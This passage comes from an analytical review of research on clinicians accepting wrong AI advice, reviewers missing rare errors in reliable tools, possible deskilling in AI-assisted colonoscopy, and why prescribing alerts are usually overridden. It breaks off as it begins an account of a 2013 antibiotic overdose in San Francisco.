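PSQH attributes clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice partly to a belief that technology analyses information better than people do. But clinicians also defer to people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. According to Sánchez, it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent either way. If belief in the superior accuracy of machines were the main reason physicians accepted the advice, the AI label should have reduced their accuracy more.

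Clinicians don't always feel less confident when they make mistakes with AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. Their confidence rose with the chatbot even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and about a third of cases showed an unjustified increase in confidence. The clinicians may have briefly doubted their first answer and then felt reassured by the chatbot's, or they may never have doubted it. The researchers in these experiments did not give clinicians different accuracy figures for the same tool, so the results can't show whether stated accuracy matters.

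### What experience changes

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

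| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the tool's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost identically. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got most of the mammograms wrong. A hospital that observed its radiologists only when the tool was right could not tell which of them would catch its errors.

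The radiologists did no round without suggestions, so the gap between the two columns does not measure only the harm from wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, and some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult for anyone. As the residents in Tsai's experiment showed, people make some of the same errors as the machine without seeing its advice.

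A preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, reports a starker contrast. They tested software that underlines signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests whether the child meets the diagnostic criteria. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees never made the right decision, while fully trained clinicians did so two-thirds of the time. However, the published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so a few different answers would have changed these rates substantially. The study is consistent with Dratsch's result but adds little to it.

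### The trial of physicians trained in AI

A randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues shows that physicians trained in AI can still be prone to accepting its wrong advice. The researchers first reported it in a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and *NEJM AI* published it in 2026. The AI Act expects providers and deployers to support their staff's AI literacy, and many hospitals will hope that such training protects their reviewers.

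The participants were 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

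Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers designed this scoring to detect uncritical acceptance.

Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

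These averages probably understate the harm in the flawed cases. If the scores cover all six cases and the planted errors affected only the three flawed ones, physicians lost an average of about 23 points per flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably even larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias, only that the course did not remove it. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Some of the gap in scores may therefore reflect help from the sound advice the better-scoring physicians received, rather than harm from the errors. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which summarises a talk on a series of related studies, reports significant gains in diagnostic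 accuracy from AI, so the benefit of sound advice could be substantial. The preprint attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but the trial's design cannot establish this.

The result still suggests that training alone is not enough. These physicians had learned to question an LLM's output, had time to do so and were free not to consult it, yet those given flawed advice scored markedly lower than those given sound advice. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard in physicians with AI training.

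### Clinicians who rely on AI too little, or selectively

Other experiments found clinicians making too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases and randomly assigned half of them access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done better by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have written poor prompts, while others may have anchored on their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. The trial tested neither explanation. If anchoring was the cause, the same habit can protect clinicians from bad advice or lead them to reject good advice, depending on whether they form their own view before seeing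 the model's.

Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that people tend to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists classifying images relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice, though overall they relied little on the AI and heavily on themselves. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) summarises these findings. It also mentions a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which intensive-care clinicians often accepted part of an AI treatment recommendation, rejected another part or delayed acting on it. Experiments that offer only "accept" and "reject" cannot record such responses.

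Choudhury and colleagues' own experiment let participants only accept or reject each recommendation, and its results were less reassuring. They recruited 59 registered nurses and nine physicians through an online panel and showed each participant 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an LLM. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants also rated their trust in each recommendation on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was correct.

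Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They also rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, about one in six, although this count includes 26 cases in which they ran out of time to answer. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they accepted correct recommendations far more often than wrong ones. They also rated their trust about 0.8 points lower on average for wrong recommendations, but this lower trust did not reliably lead them to reject the advice.

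Choudhury and colleagues warn that their averages don't establish that people sensed an error and accepted it anyway. The participants who distrusted a recommendation may have been the ones who rejected it. The study also had no group without advice, so some of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it themselves. It is still fairly safe to conclude that a hospital won't learn how often its staff accept a tool's errors by surveying them about their trust in it.

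Evidence from actual consultations is scarcer. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the clinical notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot, PreA, with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the notes did not differ significantly on diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot was usually right, we can learn little from it about how physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

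### Why the results differ

Differences in the participants' expertise account for some of the disagreement. Küper's dermatologists classified images in their own specialty, whereas most of Choudhury's participants were nurses assessing a complete diagnosis. But the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also working in their own field, and even the most experienced followed many wrong suggestions.

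Sánchez proposes that the form of the output affects how readily clinicians accept wrong advice. A clinician can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. This fits the radiologists, who received a finished rating, and Qazi's physicians. It fits the dermatologists less well, because they were also judging a classification but relied on it little. Sánchez presents the proposal as an untested hypothesis, and it probably needs to account for how ambiguous the case is. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a study by Heudel and colleagues that found automation bias was especially pronounced in ambiguous cases and in conditions that clinicians rarely see.

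The experiments also had far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, half of the cases for Qazi's exposed group and just over half of Choudhury's. Such rates inflate the total number of wrong decisions, but they may make each error easier to catch. Choudhury's participants learned after every case whether the advice had been correct, so they had good reason to become suspicious. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable. The acceptance rate, 50% in Choudhury's experiment, could therefore be much higher with a more accurate tool.

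Most of these experiments used written cases or test images, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Real consequences might make clinicians check advice more carefully, or they might make them defer to it more. The endocrinologist, for example, might defer because a decision to forgo a biopsy would have to be documented and defended. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019), a Swedish study of routine primary care, examined the records of 988 patients in whom an ECG machine had reported one of these two heart-rhythm disorders. The machine was wrong in 89 of them, or 9%. Physicians left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, without needing them. The study had no group of physicians who read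 the same ECGs without the printout, so it cannot show how many of the 36 errors physicians would have made unaided. The researchers also had to judge from patient records whether a physician had corrected the machine.

Physicians in that study missed 40% of the machine's errors, yet clinicians often say they disregard these printouts. In the interviews reported in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most participants said they did not trust automatic ECG interpretation. One recalled that ignoring it was probably the first thing people learn about reading an ECG. The interviewees were not the Swedish physicians and may be better at disregarding the printouts. But general distrust of a tool, like the lower trust in Choudhury's experiment, does not guarantee that a clinician will reject a particular output.

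## Detecting rare errors and a system that is failing

The ECG machine in the Swedish primary-care study was wrong in 9% of patients. A hospital would hope to buy a tool that errs less often, but a more accurate tool is harder to supervise. If the thyroid tool is right 98 times in 100, the endocrinologist has to pick out two wrong outputs among 98 right ones. They also have to notice if a software update or a new ultrasound machine makes the tool worse.

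### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

People check a system less after a long run of correct output, a habit that automation researchers call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices. Shifting attention away from a reliable system is often sensible. An endocrinologist who has checked 50 flags and found them all correct has good reason to spend the next few minutes on the patient instead, even though the next flag may be wrong.

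People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Cancer is even rarer in breast screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

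Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect occurs in a working clinic in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where cancer was common. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in daily practice, where the miss rate was as high as 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Some of the gap may arise because radiologists concentrate harder in a research session than on an ordinary working day.

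The usual explanation is that rarity changes how people decide, not how well they see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence people need before they report a target and one for how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, and this accounts for most of the extra misses. Demanding more evidence usually reduces false alarms too. Of the seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, improved detection of rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

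Feedback can also make the problem worse. Someone who learns after every case whether they were right will mostly learn that they were right to report nothing, and Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which this made people more reluctant to report a target. In recent tests with road hazards and abnormal blood cells, the effect largely disappeared without feedback. Feedback does not easily explain the mammography result, because screening radiologists rarely find out immediately whether they missed a cancer. But they know from experience that cancer is rare, and that expectation may be enough to produce the effect.

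These experiments involved rare objects in images, whereas a reviewer looks for rare errors in a tool's output. The two tasks are most alike when the tool misses disease, because its misses are rarer than the disease itself. If four in 1,000 women have cancer and the software misses one in five of those cancers, a reader will see a cancer that the software missed about once in 1,250 examinations.

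### When review reduces errors

A reviewer can also reject an output that was right, so review can add errors as well as remove them. Consider a tool whose output is either "suspicious" or "not suspicious". With only two options, changing a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. For each output, the reviewer removes *e* × *c* errors on average and introduces (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore reduces errors only if:

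*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs checked by a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 3% of the correct ones.

| | Tool wrong 2% of the time | Tool wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors before review** | 20 | 100 |
| **Errors the reviewer corrects** | 12 | 60 |
| **Errors the reviewer introduces** | about 29 | 27 |
| **Errors after review** | about 37 | 67 |

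The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but nearly doubles the better tool's errors and removes a third of the worse tool's. Review reduces total errors only when the tool's error rate is above *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), which is 4.8% for this reviewer. To improve on the tool with a 2% error rate while still catching 60% of its errors, the reviewer would have to change fewer than about 1.2% of its correct outputs.

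Real reviewers may do worse than this. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the participants, mostly nurses, rejected half of the wrong recommendations and about 16% of the correct ones. If those rates held for other tools, and everyone who rejected a wrong recommendation then found the right answer, review would reduce errors only for tools that were wrong at least about a quarter of the time.

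The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, but they seldom are. If the 12 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 29 new ones were needless biopsies, many patients would still want the review. On these figures, the review does more good than harm if a corrected error is, on average, at least two and a half times as serious as an introduced one.

The values of *c* and *f* can also change for the same reviewer. If the prevalence effect carries over to tool errors, both will tend to fall as the tool improves, so a hospital that measures them on a test set full of errors may find that neither holds in the clinic. In a nominal review, the reviewer corrects no errors and introduces none, so both values are zero and patients are exposed to the tool's full error rate.

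### A trial with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system gets worse while people are using it. They recruited 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students in Germany, and they call all 48 participants physicians, including the students.

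Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong. Participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

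Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The other half had to classify the sound first and could then revise their answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second group to catch more errors.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there, compared with the 50% that random guessing would have caught. The 58% is close to the 60% in the worked example.

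Cognitive forcing did not help. The two groups did not differ significantly overall, and in the last block the participants who had committed to an answer first did worse (52% compared with 65%). Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the low score was not just due to harder recordings. Every time these participants switched to the AI's answer in the last block, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

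Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The participants' confidence in their unaided answers fell even though their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. The advertised 96% may have contributed, but every participant saw the same figure, so the trial cannot isolate its effect.

They also propose two standards for successful oversight. The physician and AI together should either outperform the AI alone or do no worse than the physician alone. The first standard is the same as the condition for useful review, and participants failed it in the first block, when they scored 81% with an AI that was 90% reliable. To score that low, they must have gone against between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, far more than the 3% in the worked example. From the second block onward, they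 outperformed the AI but did worse than unaided participants. Counting that as success seems too generous, since a single right answer was enough to beat the AI in the last block.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The published procedure includes no feedback on individual answers, so participants probably had little evidence of the decline except their own disagreements with the AI.

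Such disagreements are weak evidence of a moderate decline in the AI's reliability. Suppose a participant is right 80% of the time unaided and makes mistakes independently of the AI. They would disagree with a 90% reliable AI on an average of 2.6 recordings in ten, and with a 60% reliable one on 4.4. Even an attentive person could attribute that difference to chance. Missing the decline is harder to excuse in the last block, where the same participant would have disagreed with an average of eight recommendations in ten.

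The setting was artificial, with participants working on a single task in a quiet room, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the decline. Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. They expect real malfunctions to be subtler and real working conditions to make detection harder. The trial also provides little evidence about complacency after months of good performance, since participants had only ten recordings with a mostly reliable AI before it deteriorated.

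Poor performance can go unrecognised for a long time, even in a widely used product. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later validation on 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could see that an individual alert was false, but a missed case produced no alert for them to question. Hospitals and developers can detect this kind of failure more easily because they can compare results across many patients.

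### Whether reviewers lose the skill

To catch a tool's error, a reviewer usually has to be able to do some of the tool's work unaided. Deskilling would gradually lower *c*, even in a reviewer who stayed attentive. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the exam.

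Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist had AI. The researchers compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for differences between the patients.

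This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that clinicians with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", not to lost ability.

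Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many adenomas they find. The patients also differed, but one known difference should have raised detection, because the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and endoscopists found adenomas more often in men.

Two further results make deskilling a less convincing explanation. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures with AI. That is also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, which suggests that something affected all procedures, with or without AI. In comments published in The Hospitalist, the Polish researchers say the decline was stronger in centres that started with higher detection rates. They take this as a sign that even skilled practitioners are susceptible,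 but centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next by chance alone.

Later studies have not reproduced the decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients and found that detection without AI did not fall. However, endoscopists usually improve with practice, and that improvement could have hidden some loss of skill.

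Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori was also one of the Polish researchers. The measure was the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

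| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced (7)** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced (6)** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI. After AI was removed, neither group's polyp detection differed significantly from its level before AI. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change in their group. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients. The Polish estimate for adenomas, which was adjusted for such differences, was 0.69. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

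Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were alternating between procedures with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the decline may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. The Japanese result fits this explanation less well, because that centre also ran both kinds of procedure side by side.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, propose "skill reallocation" instead of deskilling. On their account, endoscopists who can rely on the software for spotting polyps practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent or misleading. But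 reviewing a detection tool depends on the very skill that they expect endoscopists to practise less. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

All three colonoscopy studies measured how many growths endoscopists found without AI. None tested whether endoscopists using AI became worse at finding growths the AI missed, which is the ability oversight requires. A decline in unaided detection would make that plausible, but endoscopists could also keep their unaided skill and stop using it whenever the software was running.

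AI can raise detection overall even if it causes some deskilling. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) reports on a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others. A quarter of the 124 endoscopists surveyed worried about relying on AI too much. The study's first author, Jason Dominitz, considers it an open question whether the devices will make experienced endoscopists worse at finding precancerous polyps on their own.

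## Why clinicians override most alerts

In many of the experiments on wrong advice, clinicians accepted it too readily, but they dismiss most of the pop-up warnings in prescribing software. Some of these overrides harm patients, but many are sound.

### From trigger to click

Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, an anticoagulant. Together the drugs can cause serious bleeding. When the doctor signs the order, the software checks it against a table of rules, finds one for this combination and shows an alert. Other alerts come from a statistical model that gives the patient a risk score. The software shows these alerts if the score passes a threshold that the vendor or hospital chose.

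This is an interruptive alert, because the doctor cannot continue without responding. The doctor can cancel the ibuprofen or keep it. Keeping it may require picking a reason from a short menu or typing one in. One more click closes the box, and the software logs an override.

Some alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medications, a job that pharmacists and physicians share. It fires if a physician starts before the pharmacist has finished. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician objected to alerts that appear when someone opens a patient's chart, because people open charts with some other goal in mind.

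The reasons clinicians log for overriding alerts are a poor guide to what they were thinking. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). A doctor who actually did either had heeded the warning, but the software still counted an override. Other reasons are even less informative. In three months, 73 American pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts and chose "Clinician Reviewed" for 89.4% of them, which could mean a careful check or a nominal one.

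### How many alerts are right

Suppose 2% of patients have a condition, and an alert for it fires for 80% of patients who have it (a sensitivity of 80%) and 10% of those who don't (a specificity of 90%). Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and 16 of them trigger the alert. So do 98 of the 980 patients without the condition. Clinicians therefore see 114 alerts, of which about one in seven is correct.

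A clinician who judged all 114 alerts correctly would override 98 of them (86%), the same rate as one who dismissed 98 at random and missed most of the patients who needed attention.

| | Judges every alert correctly | Dismisses alerts at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts overridden** | 98 (86%) | 98 (86%) |
| **True alerts acted on** | 16 | about 2 |
| **False alerts acted on** | 0 | about 14 |

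A hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts, but it will usually miss more patients. If specificity rose to 95% and sensitivity fell to 60%, there would be 49 false alerts and 12 true ones. About one alert in five would be right, but the software would miss eight patients instead of four.

Most of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, largely because few patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In the 2021 validation by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, about 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of these and gave a false alert in 17% of hospitalisations without sepsis. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, that is about 23 true alerts and 158 false ones, so one alert in eight was right. Many of the true alerts also came too late to matter, because clinicians had already started treatment. These figures describe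 the version before Epic's 2022 revision, which Epic advised hospitals to train on their own patients' data before using.

### Override rates since 2006

Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts in a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Recent figures are similar. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint without peer review, puts the pooled override rate for drug-drug interaction alerts at 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. The two reviews cover different kinds of alert, so they cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that two decades of newer software solved the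 problem.

Most of these figures come from software logs. Bell, Garfield and colleagues instead watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital for their 2018 paper, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

An alert can be worth having even if clinicians usually dismiss it. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes an alert that suggested a pill instead when clinicians ordered an intravenous antibiotic. It appeared 6,585 times over 22 months and clinicians accepted it only 23.2% of the time, but that still produced more than 1,500 switches and saved at least $66,976 in direct costs.

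### Whether the overrides were justified

Judging whether an override was justified requires examining the case, as Karen Nanji and colleagues did at a 793-bed teaching hospital over three years. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, physicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of the overrides were appropriate. The appropriate share was only 2.2% for alerts about the patient's kidney function and 26.4% for alerts about the patient's age.

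In an earlier outpatient study by Nanji's group, which HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts* summarises, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), and about half of the overrides were appropriate. The hospital's override rate was 20 percentage points higher, but clinicians wrongly overrode a similar share of all alerts in both settings, roughly 29% in the hospital and 26% among outpatients. A manager comparing only the override rates would conclude that the hospital had a much worse problem.

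Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston also examined whether overrides led to harm. Two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides in six intensive-care units against preset criteria and found 81.6% of them appropriate. Actual or possible drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these were possible injuries, meaning that the patient's illness might have caused them instead. Still, the gap suggests that the pharmacists' judgments reflected a real difference in risk.

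The Boston hospital had recently replaced its own record system with a commercial one, and the number of alerts had risen about fivefold. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in the study concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old system had not flagged. Reviewers judged these alerts clinically insignificant and the overrides mostly appropriate. Whether overriding kidney alerts seems reckless or sensible can therefore depend on which rules a hospital switches on.

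Chart reviewers rarely check the alerts that clinicians accepted, but *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covered both accepted and overridden alerts. It examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, and only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. Physicians had overridden 200 and accepted 182, so at least 154 of the accepted alerts were irrelevant. The 7.3% is unusually low because of the choice of drugs, but the result shows that accepting an alert is no better evidence of good judgment than overriding one.

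Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that it was hard to switch off these alerts safely across a whole hospital because physicians differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how closely they monitored patients. A warning that is unnecessary on one ward may be the only safeguard on another, even if its override rate across the hospital is high.

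### What counts as alert fatigue

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but researchers seldom define it precisely enough to test. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one had a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, and just three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

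*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* treats high override rates as one dimension of alert fatigue. By that definition, a clinician who correctly dismissed all 98 false alerts in the worked example would count as fatigued. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* rejects equating overrides with fatigue, because an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision.

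Ancker and colleagues tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded by too many uninformative alerts, or they might become desensitised to alerts they see repeatedly. The data covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. They typically received more than 4,000 clinical reminders a year, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and about 1,000 drug alerts. They accepted around a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts.

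The results supported the overload explanation. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of accepting a reminder by 30%. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were such repeats. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. A clinician who had a good reason to continue a drug in March probably still has it in June, so these repeated overrides may not be as mindless as they look.

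Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation in six newly introduced reminders. Responses peaked early and then declined only for a flu-vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine. But six reminders is a small sample, and in an earlier trial that the paper cites, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

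The study also found no effect of workload, but it measured workload by patients and visits per year, so a part-time doctor with a frantic clinic would count as having a light workload. The result is weak evidence about whether clinicians dismiss more alerts when rushed.

Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes. This would distinguish fatigue from sensible dismissal, but it would require repeated chart review. It could also miss the worst systems, where alerts are so bad that clinicians ignore them from the first day and the baseline is already too low to fall further.

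They also suggest comparing types of alert, because a fatigued clinician should dismiss all types at similar rates. In the Boston intensive-care units, clinicians overrode 97% of dose alerts but only 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they were evidently still distinguishing between types.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, about 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine there, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The blog Isegoria reprints long extracts.

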